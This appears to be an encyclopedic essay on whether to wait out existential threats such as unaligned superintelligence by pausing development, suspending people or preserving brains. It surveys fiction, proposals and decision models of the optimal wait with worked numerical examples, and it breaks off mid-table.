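# Waiting out an existential threat: pausing development, suspending people and preserving the dying

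## What it means to wait out a threat

A waiting strategy postpones a dangerous step, or takes people out of active life, until a threat has passed or someone has solved it. The idea appears in arguments about artificial intelligence, in writing on cryonics (storing people at very low temperatures after legal death, in the hope of reviving them) and, at much greater length, in science fiction.

Suppose a country's laboratories are a few years away from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody knows how to make sure such a system would do what people want, and research on that problem is moving too slowly. The government could ban the last steps of development until the research catches up. If medicine allowed it, the government could also put much of the population to sleep and leave a small staff to guard the sleepers and continue the research.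 Or it could keep the ban and preserve the brains of citizens who die before it ends. All of these options gain time, but they make the machine safer only if somebody uses that time well. Each could also fail in ways that building the machine at once could not.

One reason to consider waiting is that some mistakes would leave nobody to learn from them. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that trial and error, the way people have learned to live with fires, epidemics and car accidents, is useless against a disaster that ends the species. One of his examples resembles the AI case. He thought tiny self-replicating robots able to destroy the biosphere would be considerably easier to build than a defence against them, so he expected a period of vulnerability in which people would have to keep the technology out of the wrong hands. He also thought this would be hard,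 since making such robots requires no rare isotopes or large, easily spotted factories.

### Why a wait without end is a failure

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The risk of losing that potential matters most for waiting. Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four kinds. In the kind he called a "crunch", human life continues in some form, but something permanently stops it from developing further. A crunch can follow mass death, as when the survivors of a nuclear war never regain modern technology, but it can also happen without mass death. One possible cause he listed was a world government, religious or ecological in outlook, that halts technological progress and has good enough surveillance to put down every revolt.

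Permanence makes this a catastrophe. Bostrom would class a dark age that covers the whole planet and then lifts as an endurable disaster. By the same reasoning, a thirty-year ban on a dangerous technology does endurable harm, perhaps a lot of it, while a ban that nobody can ever lift belongs in the same category as extinction. People living in the fortieth year of a ban may have no way to tell which kind they are in. Anyone who proposes to wait should therefore state an exit condition, the event or evidence that would end the pause or wake the people in suspension. Strong surveillance and a single world authority would help a ban hold, but Bostrom feared that they could also make stagnation permanent.

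He thought a crunch was much less likely than sudden extinction and advised readers not to let it dominate their thinking. But he added that the crunch scenarios would need a closer look if technological and economic development slowed substantially. A long deliberate pause would be such a slowdown.

The definition of existential catastrophe is open to dispute. Greaves (2023) surveys the rival versions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and finds it unclear what the notion amounts to. One choice is whether to judge a catastrophe by how things turn out or by the prospects at the time. For a pause in development, the two approaches can date the catastrophe centuries apart. If we judge by prospects, it happens on the day the ban becomes practically impossible to lift, even if everyone goes on living comfortably. Whether it is a catastrophe by outcome depends on whether some later generation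 manages to end the ban anyway.

*Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to using one term for both extinction and stagnation. It argues that preventing extinction is a priority on most ethical and empirical views, while how much weight stagnation deserves is a separate question. The objection is a strong one for waiting strategies, because a long pause may make extinction less likely and stagnation more likely, and a single total for "existential risk" hides that tradeoff. Someone who cares only about extinction will accept a longer pause, with a weaker guarantee that it ends, than someone who cares about both.

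### Three ways to wait

A *pause* is a deliberate halt to developing or deploying a technology while people go on living as usual. *Suspension* means greatly slowing or stopping a living person's metabolism, with the intention of reversing this later. It could in principle be done through torpor, the reversible state of low metabolism and body temperature seen in hibernating animals, or through cryopreservation, storage at temperatures so low that biological change almost stops. *Brain preservation* means chemically fixing or cooling a brain after legal death so that its structure lasts, in the hope of later revival.

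| Form | What stops | Who stays active | What has to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The dangerous activity | Everyone | Everybody able to continue must comply; safety work must advance; someone must be able and willing to lift the halt |
| Suspension | The metabolism of the sleepers, and any work they were doing | Caretakers: the people or machines that guard the sleepers and work on the threat | Bodies must survive the whole period; the caretakers must last as long, and must pick the right moment to wake people |
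| Brain preservation | Decay after legal death | Everyone still living | The stored structure must hold what made the person who they were; a later society must be able to revive them, and want to |

Only pausing development acts directly on the threat. Suspending people changes who is exposed to it, and only for some threats. A person suspended underground might outlast a famine or a decade of bad air, but would have no protection against a hostile superintelligence. Suspension would slow the development of a superintelligence only if the people building it were suspended too, which would amount to a pause.

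Suspension and brain preservation carry very different risks, though writers often conflate them because both may end in a tank of liquid nitrogen. A failed suspension kills someone who would otherwise have been alive, whereas a person whose preservation fails would have died anyway. A method with poor odds might therefore be worth offering to the dying but indefensible for the healthy. No one can yet suspend a human being for the years that a threat might last, so suspension remains a hypothetical way to wait one out.

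Preservation can also be combined with a pause in development. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that if a good future has to include the people now alive, then even a smooth transition to that future eighty years from now would count as an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead. He allowed exceptions for a breakthrough in life extension or widespread cryonics. By this reasoning, preservation might make a long pause tolerable to those who would die during it. Bostrom left open whether people now alive deserve that special standing.

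### The idea in fiction

Novelists worked out the practical problems of mass suspension before anyone else did. Their plots are useful as lists of what could go wrong, though they aren't evidence of anything.

In Vernor Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people can wait inside a "bobble", a sphere where time stands still for a set length of outside time. Those whose bobbles burst after a certain date in the twenty-third century find the Earth empty of human beings. The cause may have been an alien attack or a technological singularity, in which accelerating progress carried everyone else into some other kind of existence. One couple, the Korolevs, spend fifty million years gathering the stragglers to restart civilisation, and calculate that they will have just enough genetic diversity to do it. The stasis works perfectly throughout, but their plan depends on who controls the timer. Someone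 breaks into the computers that run the bobbles, shuts Marta Korolev out, and stretches the group's stasis far beyond the intended length, leaving her to die alone on a deserted planet.

In Vinge's later novel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), the inhabitants of the planet Arachna hibernate while their star is dark, for 215 of every 250 years. They know roughly when it will relight, so they have little need to decide when to wake.

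In the Chinese novelist Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem* (2014 in English), a virtual-reality game shows a planet whose inhabitants must wait out a threat without being able to predict when it will end. Their sun moves without any visible pattern. Mild "Stable Eras" last anywhere from a day to a century and are separated by periods of lethal heat and cold. The inhabitants survive these periods by drying themselves into rolls of fibre, which soldiers stack in stone warehouses and later throw into lakes to revive. The king stays awake in a thick-walled pyramid and decides, normally by intuition, when to wake the country.

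A scholar offers him something better, a forecast of several short eras, with their lengths in days, followed by three years and nine months of calm. The king tests it before acting. The short eras arrive close to schedule, the long calm begins, and after twenty days of regular sunrises he gives the order. Reviving everybody takes eight days. That night the people light bonfires to celebrate, and in the morning the sun does not come up. Some people dry out again in time to reach the warehouses, but many others lie abandoned in the fields. The cold lasts forty-eight years and destroys the civilisation. The king had an exit condition and checked it, which is more than most proposals do. It still failed, because getting a few short eras roughly right was little evidence that the method could predict a long one.

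Storage also goes badly. Rats have chewed through some sleepers' limbs and heads. Torn bodies litter the roads, where travellers talk of burning them for warmth or eating them. Those who are revived learn that a different king now rules.

The humans in the trilogy use suspension for individuals. In *Death's End* (2016 in English), the last volume, planners call hibernation a "relatively mature technology" and consider sending one sleeping envoy to meet an alien fleet. They allot 110 kilograms to the hull and hibernation equipment, but have no idea how anyone would wake the envoy two centuries later. Gu Shi's story *Introduction to 2181 Overture, Second Edition*, available online from the Writing Chinese project at the University of Leeds, returns to suspension on a larger scale, with whole "cryosleep cities", of which four survived. A volcanic eruption had fouled the air for decades. The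 narrator defends those who chose to sleep by saying that the people who stayed awake had not foreseen the eruption either.

### Proposals, and how serious they are

Outside fiction, nobody seems to have published a worked-out plan for suspending most of a population, with numbers, costs, a method and a procedure for waking people.

The Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit organisation concerned with surviving existential risks, came close to the idea. *PersonalityPreserver*, an undated programme page by Rothblatt, Tandy and Van Nedervelde, suggests that people at greatest risk could wait out a threat at cryogenic temperatures while others, or machines, fight it at normal body temperature. This is the simplest form of the division between sleepers and caretakers. The suggestion takes up a single sentence, beside equally short notes on uploading minds to computers and slowing time by travelling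 near the speed of light. The page does not say how many people could sleep or who would revive them. "Those at greatest risk" is also hard to apply to a danger that threatens everyone.

An entry to Climate CoLab, an online platform that ran contests for ideas on climate change, proposes a larger plan but gives no more detail. It suggests freezing people in glaciers as a last resort, starting with the terminally ill and the suicidal, and reviving them once the technology becomes reliable. The sections of the entry form for the actions to take, who would take them, the costs and the timeline are all blank. The entry admits that nobody can yet revive a frozen body, so the plan would kill its participants if carried out today.

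Alexey Turchin's *All Possible Ways to Prevent Human Extinction Risks* (2014) gives a rough idea of where such schemes stood among the alternatives. It arranges the options on one map, from preventing a catastrophe (Plan A) through surviving it (Plan B) and leaving traces for others to find (Plan C) to improbable ideas (Plan D). The map includes pausing, under international bans and "freezing dangerous projects", and bunkers with trained crews who rotate. Frozen brains appear only among possible messages to extraterrestrial civilisations. The version dated 2014 to 2017 lists hacking the simulation we might be living in, but has no entry for putting a population to sleep.

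*The Case For Human Hibernation* (Lantin, 2025), an essay in the magazine *Palladium*, is the most developed recent case for the practice, but it proposes hibernation for long spaceflights and for carrying living memory across generations, not for waiting out a threat. Tim Lantin, a doctoral student in biomedical engineering, imagines institutions that put a volunteer to sleep and wake them at intervals as a diplomat from the past who remembers what the founders intended. He concedes that the practice could lock in outdated ideology or serve as a cruel form of exile. He leaves open what rights a hibernating person would keep and under what conditions others should wake them, and anyone planning to suspend millions of people would have to answer both questions first.

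Pausing development is far better studied. Historians can examine earlier cases in which scientists and governments halted particular lines of work. People are now demanding a pause on advanced AI, and economists, philosophers and policy researchers take several positions on it.

Brain preservation falls in between, with a small literature that includes some peer-reviewed philosophy. Thau (2020) asks whether governments should fund cryonics, encourage it or even make enrolment compulsory, and considers the most serious objection to be that the society that revives people might make them suffer. *Life-Suspending Technologies, Cryonics, and Catastrophic Risks* (2024), a paper in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, argues that people who may themselves wake up in the distant future have a selfish reason to deal with slow threats such as climate change, which they might otherwise leave to their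 descendants. The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston applies similar reasoning to AI in an essay. According to a summary by the Cryonics Society, an advocacy group, he argues that society would feel less pressure to rush dangerous AI in search of cures if dying people had a plausible way to reach future medicine. The group calls the essay speculative commentary.

In both arguments, the benefit comes from how living people behave once they expect to be preserved, so it could come even if revival never works. But it requires people to believe in revival, and so far few do. The Cryonics Society recommends cryopreservation as a way to postpone bitter social conflicts in its white paper *Cryonics as a Social Solution*, but concedes there that the technology does not yet work and that no one has been revived.

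## When waiting lowers the risk and when it adds to it

Whether a delay makes people safer depends on the kind of danger. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished *state risks* from *step risks*. A state risk accumulates for as long as people are exposed to it, so each extra year without a defence against asteroids adds to the chance that one will hit. A step risk comes from a single act, such as switching on the first superintelligence, and waiting to perform the act doesn't add to the risk. The philosopher Toby Ord calls step risks *transition risks*.

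*State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that people have some reason to end a state risk as soon as they can, because the total risk grows with time. There is no general presumption for hurrying or postponing a transition risk, since the right choice depends on what would happen in the meantime. The entry also says that natural dangers are mostly state risks and human-made ones mostly transition risks, and infers that most existential risk comes from moving into new states.

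That match is only approximate, because nuclear war and climate change are human-made risks that still accumulate year by year. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) counts both as state risks. The inference still holds on Ord's estimates, because he gives each of them about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century, against 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human goals. Someone who thinks nuclear war is far more dangerous than Ord does has more reason to hurry towards whatever would end that risk.

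### Three kinds of threat

Some threats pass by themselves. After a large asteroid impact or a nuclear war, dust or smoke high in the atmosphere would dim the sun and harvests would fail, but eventually the sky would clear. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) describes a nuclear winter lasting for years. Scientists disagree about how bad it would be. One team estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, while another expects much less soot and a milder outcome. People who have enough food and a safe place to stay can wait until crops grow again, and they can see when that happens. Suspension, if it worked, would suit this kind of threat best. Waiting does not stop an asteroid on a collision course, though, because someone has to find and deflect it.

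The threat from unsafe AI ends only if someone solves it. If research stops along with development, the AI will be just as dangerous after the wait as before it. The same would happen if a mass suspension of people included the researchers.

Other threats come from something people are doing, and lessen when they stop. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would have the opposite handedness to those of all known life. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, the group thought it likely that such bacteria would get past the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. The bacteria can't infect anyone unless somebody makes them, so a halt removes this danger for as long as it lasts. Stopping achieves less when the activity has left something behind. If governments stopped building nuclear warheads, the roughly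 12,500 that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins count in the world's arsenals would still work.

Superintelligence is like mirror bacteria in that nobody is exposed to it until somebody builds it. A civilisation willing to do without it for ever could choose never to build it. The question of how long to wait arises for people who want the benefits of superintelligence or doubt that a ban could last.

### How long to wait

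A simple model needs only three numbers. The background hazard, h, is the yearly chance of catastrophe from everything except the step. The initial transition risk, p0, is the chance of catastrophe if people take the step today. Safety progress, r, is the yearly rate at which work done during the wait reduces the transition risk.

If h stays constant, the chance of surviving T years is e^(-hT), where e is about 2.718. By then the transition risk has fallen to p0·e^(-rT), so the chance that the step goes well is one minus that amount. Multiplying the two gives the chance of surviving both the wait and the step:

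S(T) = e^(-hT) × (1 - p0·e^(-rT))

Write p for the transition risk at any given moment. Waiting slightly longer lowers p at the rate r·p, which raises the chance of success. It also exposes everyone to the background hazard, which costs h·(1 - p). Waiting pays while the gain is larger than the cost, and the best moment to stop is when they are equal, at r·p = h·(1 - p). Solving for p gives the risk that remains at the best moment:

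p* = h / (h + r)

The best wait is the time that p0 takes to fall to that level:

T* = (1/r) · ln[p0(r + h)/h]

The risk at which people should stop waiting and go ahead, p*, is the same however dangerous the step was at the start. A higher initial risk, p0, makes the wait longer. If p0 is already below p*, the formula gives a negative waiting time, which means that they should go ahead at once.

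Suppose the step has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe today, safety work cuts that risk by 5% a year, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. The best wait is then about 46 years. By then the step's risk is about 2%, and the chance of surviving both the wait and the step is about 94%, compared with 80% for going ahead immediately.

With the same numbers, a shorter wait does nearly as well. Waiting 20 years raises the chance of survival to about 91%, which achieves roughly four-fifths of the possible gain. If the wait is much too long, the chance falls again. It is 90% after 100 years and back to 80% after about 223 years, because by then the background hazard has cancelled everything the safety work gained.

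If r is zero, meaning the pause brings no safety progress, the transition risk stays at 20% and the formula becomes 0.8 × e^(-hT). Each year of waiting then lowers the chance of survival, which is about 76% after 46 years. A little progress may not be enough either. In this example, no wait is worthwhile unless r exceeds 0.4% a year.

The best wait is longest when progress is slow but still fast enough to outweigh the background hazard. When progress is 1% a year, the best wait is about 79 years, but at 20% it is only about 18 because the work is nearly done by then.

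The formula also assumes that a successful step ends the background hazard. McAleese defends this for superintelligence by arguing that an aligned system, one that does what people want, would be powerful enough to eliminate all further risks. That is a large claim, and the case for hurrying depends on it. If the background hazard continued unchanged after the step, people would face it whether or not they waited, so waiting until the transition risk stopped falling would not make them less safe.

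### Binder's model

Damon Binder published a model of the same tradeoff in 2021. According to Bostrom's summary in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the best time to take the step is when its chance of success is rising at a proportional rate equal to the background hazard. If another year of work would raise that chance from 90% to 90.9%, the proportional gain is 1%, so the year is worth waiting for unless its background hazard is above 1%.

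Binder's condition holds whatever path safety progress takes. If progress is steady, the condition reduces to the formula above. In his numerical example, the transition risk falls by 10% a year and the background hazard is 0.1%, so humanity should go ahead once the transition risk has fallen to about 1%.

His model also implies that if the background hazard never drops below some fixed level, people should eventually take the step however dangerous it is, because waiting for ever would mean certain extinction. But at a hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving stays above one half for nearly 700 years, and people could use some of that time to lower the hazard.

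A government with rivals may treat its own destruction as the catastrophe to avoid, even if the rest of humanity would survive it, and so use a higher h in the model. For example, if it puts that hazard at 1% a year and safety progress is 10%, it would accept a transition risk of about 9%, while humanity as a whole should wait until the risk falls to 1%.

Binder therefore warned that spreading a safety technique could backfire by making the step just safe enough for a selfish actor to take. His model does not quite support this, because without the technique the same government would keep waiting until its risk fell to 9% and then go ahead anyway. The technique does harm only if the extra years of waiting would have brought something better, such as an agreement among rivals to wait longer.

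### How large is the background hazard?

The evidence on natural dangers is fairly good. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) bounds the risk using how long humans have already survived. If the yearly chance of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(-μt). *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true figure is almost certainly lower. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance of surviving that long would still be only one in ten, so the true figure is likely lower than that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, reduces that likely limit to 1 in 870,000.

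Only a species that has survived can do this calculation, so a long record might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection by modelling how long a species needs to become capable of science. If chance affects that time, the few species that become capable of science in a very dangerous world would mostly do so unusually fast, and so would have short histories. A long history is therefore still evidence of safety. In their simplest model, correcting for this survivor effect less than doubles the upper limits. The argument fails if becoming capable of science takes a long and nearly fixed time, which they consider implausible.

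The limits cover only dangers that are no worse today than they were for our ancestors. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the risk researcher Seth Baum, who warns that a natural disaster could interact with weaknesses in modern civilisation that early humans did not have, such as fragile supply systems.

No comparable record exists for human-made dangers. People have lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years, which by the same one-in-ten standard rules out only yearly hazards above roughly 3% (an illustrative calculation). That is little help when the model's answer depends on tenths of a percent. The available figures are therefore judgements. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about 1 in 6, and a 2008 survey of risk experts gave a 19% chance of extinction before 2100. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that critics find some of Ord's estimates too high,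 and that such estimates rest on little empirical evidence.

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports on a 2022 tournament that asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, to estimate existential risks. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

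All of these totals include AI, so none of them is quite the h that the model needs. If superintelligence is the step, its danger belongs in p0. So do the risk estimates in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to advanced AI causing human extinction or something equally bad.

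Forecasts of smaller disasters do not measure h either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a median expert estimate of 62% for a major AI-driven harm event by 2050, but an event counts if it kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

McAleese separates AI from other existential risks. Using Ord's figures, he estimates that the state risks, including natural dangers, nuclear war and environmental damage, total 0.003% a year. Risks from new technologies other than AI are far larger. Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and two broader groups of human-made risks 1 in 30 and 1 in 50. Together these come to about 8%, or a little under 0.1% a year if spread evenly over a century, which is close to the value in the worked example.

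The table shows the best wait under these estimates. The calculations are illustrative and keep p0 at 20% and r at 5% a year. The forecasters' total includes AI, so it overstates their background hazard.

| Basis for the background hazard | h per year | Best wait | Chance of surviving wait and step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction, lowest limit from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | 0.0001% | about 180 years | over 99.9% |
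| Natural dangers, nuclear war and environmental damage, from McAleese | 0.003% | about 116 years | 99.6% |
| All causes of extinction, median superforecaster | 0.013% | about 87 years | 98.6% |
| New technologies other than AI, Ord's figures | 0.08% | about 50 years | 94% |

Estimates of the hazard h differ by a factor of several hundred, but the best wait changes less than fourfold. With r at 5%, each tenfold reduction in h lengthens the best wait by about 46 years. Uncertainty about h therefore matters less to the decision whether to wait at all than the range of estimates suggests, at least while safety work keeps advancing at that rate.

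### When the rates change

The background hazard is unlikely to stay constant. In an interview about his book *The Precipice*, Ord told Andy Fitch that human-made risks overtook natural ones only with the atomic bomb, and that he expects new ones to arise faster and faster as human power grows. If the hazard in the worked example began at 0.1% and rose by 3% a year, the best wait would drop from 46 years to about 29. People would then take the step at a risk of nearly 5%, and their overall chance of survival would be 91%.

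Spreading the danger of new technologies evenly over the years also leaves out spikes in risk, such as the one that the first self-replicating nanotechnology would bring. If superintelligence came first and went well, it might help people through that transition, which McAleese calls the strongest argument for speeding up superintelligence. But hurrying also leaves less time to make superintelligence safe, and he thinks this could cancel or outweigh the benefit. He prefers to slow all the dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, an approach that Bostrom named *differential technological development*. In the model's terms, this would keep h low during the wait. McAleese acknowledges that it also requires far more cooperation than halting one technology.

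Waiting can itself raise h. If computer hardware keeps getting cheaper during a pause in AI, more and more groups will be able to build a superintelligence. In McAleese's worst case, anyone could build one on a personal computer, and a single risky step would have become a permanent danger. The pause might also lead to permanent stagnation, which counts as an existential catastrophe. If that possibility added another 0.1% a year to the hazard in the worked example, the best wait would fall to about 33 years.

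The model treats h and the transition risk as independent, but war may link them. McAleese considers a nuclear war unlikely to end humanity, but a war between great powers could destroy the cooperation that a careful transition needs. Ord told Fitch that ruling out great-power war might remove a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century. Even a disaster that kills nobody in the laboratories can leave the survivors poorer, more suspicious of each other, and less willing to wait.

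Steady safety progress is the weaker of the model's two main assumptions. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research lowers this by about one percentage point, though he calls both numbers very uncertain. His estimate also has the risk falling by the same amount each year, whereas the model above has it falling by a fixed proportion. If the yearly reduction stays the same and the background hazard is below 1%, people should wait until the transition risk is gone. If the reductions get smaller each year, as they do in the model, it makes sense to stop waiting while some risk remains.

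McAleese found that state risks alone would permit a delay of a thousand years. He still advises against waiting hundreds of years, because he expects returns from safety research to diminish while the danger from other technologies continues.

Progress might also stall. Suppose that in the worked example it stops after ten years, with the transition risk at 12%. Going ahead then gives an 87% chance of survival, while waiting the full 46 years as originally planned gives 84%. A fixed date is therefore a poor exit condition, and a better one depends on whether the research is still reducing the risk.

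Bostrom expects progress to be fastest once researchers have a powerful system and can study it under controlled conditions before releasing it. Until then, they have to practise on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. He expects very rapid progress for the first weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, moderate progress for several years, and very little after that.

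If he is right, a year of waiting just before deployment is worth much more than a year now. But waiting then also requires people to hold a dangerous system without releasing it or losing control of it, when they are most tempted to use it. The expected burst is a conjecture, since nobody has yet had such a system to work on.

### Waiting for information

Delay can be worth something even if the step never becomes safer, because people may learn how dangerous it is. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the classic version of this idea in 1974, for decisions such as whether to build on a natural area. Developers who wait can still build next year, but once they build, the natural area is lost for good. If better information about the area's value is coming, being able to decide later is itself valuable, and this value is now usually called *option value*. It exists only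 if one of the choices is hard to reverse and the information could change the decision.

Suppose the 20% risk of the dangerous step in the worked example is an average, and the step is equally likely to have a 2% risk or a 38% risk, but nobody knows which. Without further information, the best plan is still to wait 46 years, which gives a 94% chance of survival.

Now suppose a reliable test can show at the start whether the risk is 2% or 38%. If it is 2%, people can go ahead almost immediately. If it is 38%, they should wait about 59 years. The overall chance of survival rises to about 95%, and the average wait falls from 46 years to about 30. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding a long, needless delay when the step is fairly safe.

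Real tests would be less reliable. Bostrom modelled imperfect tests, measuring outcomes in years of life for people now alive. The decision-maker does not know which of seven possible values, from 1% to 99%, is a newly built system's risk of causing catastrophe. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing the test equals its risk at that moment. Such tests can rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they expose extremely dangerous systems.

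Under the best plan in this model, the decision-maker launches fairly soon if the system keeps passing its tests and holds back if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a launch date in advance. The measured benefit is small, which Bostrom attributes partly to having made the tests rare and insensitive. He adds that the tests' value depends crucially on whether those in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

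Arrow and Fisher's reasoning supports delaying a step that cannot be undone when people can end the delay whenever they choose. A pause that nobody can lift would lose this advantage, because it would also be an irreversible choice made before people had the information they were waiting for.

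## What waiting costs people alive now and people not yet born

The formulas so far measure only whether humanity survives. Even if the wait succeeds, people die while it lasts and the benefits of the step arrive later. Philosophers disagree about whose losses to count. On the *impersonal view*, possible future people count as well as existing ones, so it is a loss if they never exist. On the *person-affecting view*, what matters is how an act affects people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. For superintelligence, switching from the impersonal view to the person-affecting view can change the best wait from several decades to none.

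### Lives lost per second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives are lost to delay on the impersonal view. He imagined a civilisation that spreads through the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, and uses the energy of its stars to run simulated human minds. He assumed about 10^13 stars, each able to power 10^42 computing operations a second, and allowed 10^17 operations a second for each mind. Those figures allow 10^38 minds to run at once. If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives.

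A century has about 3 billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29. For readers who doubt that a civilisation could simulate people, he gives a lower estimate of over 10^13, or ten trillion, potential lives per second, which assumes 10 billion biological humans around each star. He says the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge.

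Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly, even though this looks like an argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a realistic delay of years or decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

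He doesn't spell out the arithmetic, but if the usable future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable, 1% of the future's value is 10 million years' worth. A longer future makes a longer delay acceptable.

On this view, delay does almost no harm apart from the risks people run while they wait. A year's delay loses about a billionth of the future, far less than the background hazard of one in a thousand a year in the last section's worked example, so the best wait in that example is still 46 years.

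The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes that writers often use Bostrom's phrase for what humanity would lose by going extinct, although his title refers to the much smaller loss from delayed technological development.

### Objections to counting possible people

One objection is that a person who never exists loses nothing. The philosopher Thornley observes that if we decline to create somebody who would have had a good life, no existing person is worse off. By this reasoning, nobody loses anything from Bostrom's ten trillion missing lives per second.

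The usual defence of this position is that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and that existing can't be better or worse for a person than never existing. *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, an essay on the same forum, objects that these premises also imply that creating a miserable person isn't bad, since never existing would not have been better for that person. They also imply that creating people who are barely happy is no worse than creating different people who are very happy.

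Many philosophers would rather hold that we must not create people who would suffer, but have no duty to create people who would be happy. They then need a reason for treating the two cases differently. The second implication also matters for a long pause, which would change who meets whom and so who is born. Someone who accepted both premises could not object that a pause would leave later generations poor and unfree, if those generations were made up of different people.

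Another objection is that the impersonal sum, taken literally, would justify sacrificing most of the eight billion people now alive for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. If there could be 10^23 people or more, those eight billion barely affect the total. We can avoid this conclusion by giving possible people some weight without letting their number settle every question. But then we can't use Bostrom's exchange rate between risk and delay, which depends on adding up lives without any such limit.

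The exchange rate between existential risk and delay also depends on giving distant years the same weight as near ones. Bostrom argues that the loss from delay would still be enormous with some discounting of the future, but the exchange rate is far more sensitive to discounting. With a steady discount of 1% a year, one percentage point of existential risk is worth a delay of about one year instead of 10 million (an illustrative calculation). In the earlier worked example, this discount would have the same effect as another 1% of background hazard, and would cut the best wait from 46 years to about two. Utilitarians usually reject discounting people's welfare merely because it comes later, but governments routinely discount future benefits.

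### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom had already considered the person-affecting view in 2003. He wrote that if nobody then alive could live to see a civilisation spread among the stars, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of some six billion lives, a terrible loss but one comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. But he thought it overconfident to give less than about a 1% chance that some of them would live to see it. Given that chance, someone who cares about existing people has to weigh the risk that they die of old age against the risk of a catastrophe, and has a reason to want technology to arrive quickly.

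His 2026 working paper turns this passage into a set of models. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that an aligned superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will die anyway without surgery. The patient can wait for a better surgeon, but may die first. Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a healthy player risks death for little gain.

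The simplest of his models offers two choices, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. He estimates that people have 40 years left on average, by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% would die each year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, then launching increases life expectancy when

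(1 - x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

That threshold has drawn more attention than anything else in the paper. Bostrom has since said that the model was meant to show only that launching would raise average life expectancy at any risk below 97% if its assumptions hold, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model ignores how people feel about risk, how the gains and losses fall on different people, and the option of launching later.

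The threshold also depends on how much superintelligence would extend life. If it raised the average remaining life from 40 to only 60 years, the same calculation would give a threshold of 33%. Discounting future years by 3% annually also lowers the threshold, from 97% to about 44% in the 1,400-year case (an illustrative calculation).

### How long existing people should wait

Once waiting is possible, the question resembles the previous section's, but each person's own yearly chance of dying replaces the background hazard. Bostrom sets this death rate at m0 = 1/40, or 2.5% a year, before superintelligence and m1 = 1/1,400 a year after a successful launch. As before, the risk of catastrophe after t years is p0·e^(-rt), where r = -ln(1 - g) and g is the fraction by which the risk falls each year.

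The expected number of years left to a person alive today has two parts: the years before the launch, and the years after it if the person lives to see it and it succeeds:

E(t) = (1 - e^(-m0·t))/m0 + e^(-m0·t) × (1 - p0·e^(-rt)) × 1/m1

Setting the rate of change of E to zero gives the best time to launch:

t* = (1/r) · ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 - m1)]

A negative answer again means going ahead at once.

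Suppose that an immediate launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that research cuts this risk by 10% a year. Then r is 0.105, the expression inside the logarithm is about 2.68, and the best wait is about 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19%. In the model, a fifth of the people alive at the start die before the launch, but average remaining life expectancy is about 910 years, compared with 700 for launching immediately.

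The risk at which people should stop waiting is (m0 - m1)/(m0 + r), which doesn't depend on the starting risk or the date. A society could therefore repeat the calculation every year for whoever was alive at the time without delaying the launch forever, as long as research kept reducing the risk and death rates stayed the same.

The table compares this answer with the one from the earlier survival formula, which considers only whether humanity survives. All the calculations are illustrative and start from a 50% risk. The survival columns use a background hazard of 0.1% a year.

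| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait for existing people | Risk at launch | Best wait for humanity's survival | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% | about 170 years | 9% |
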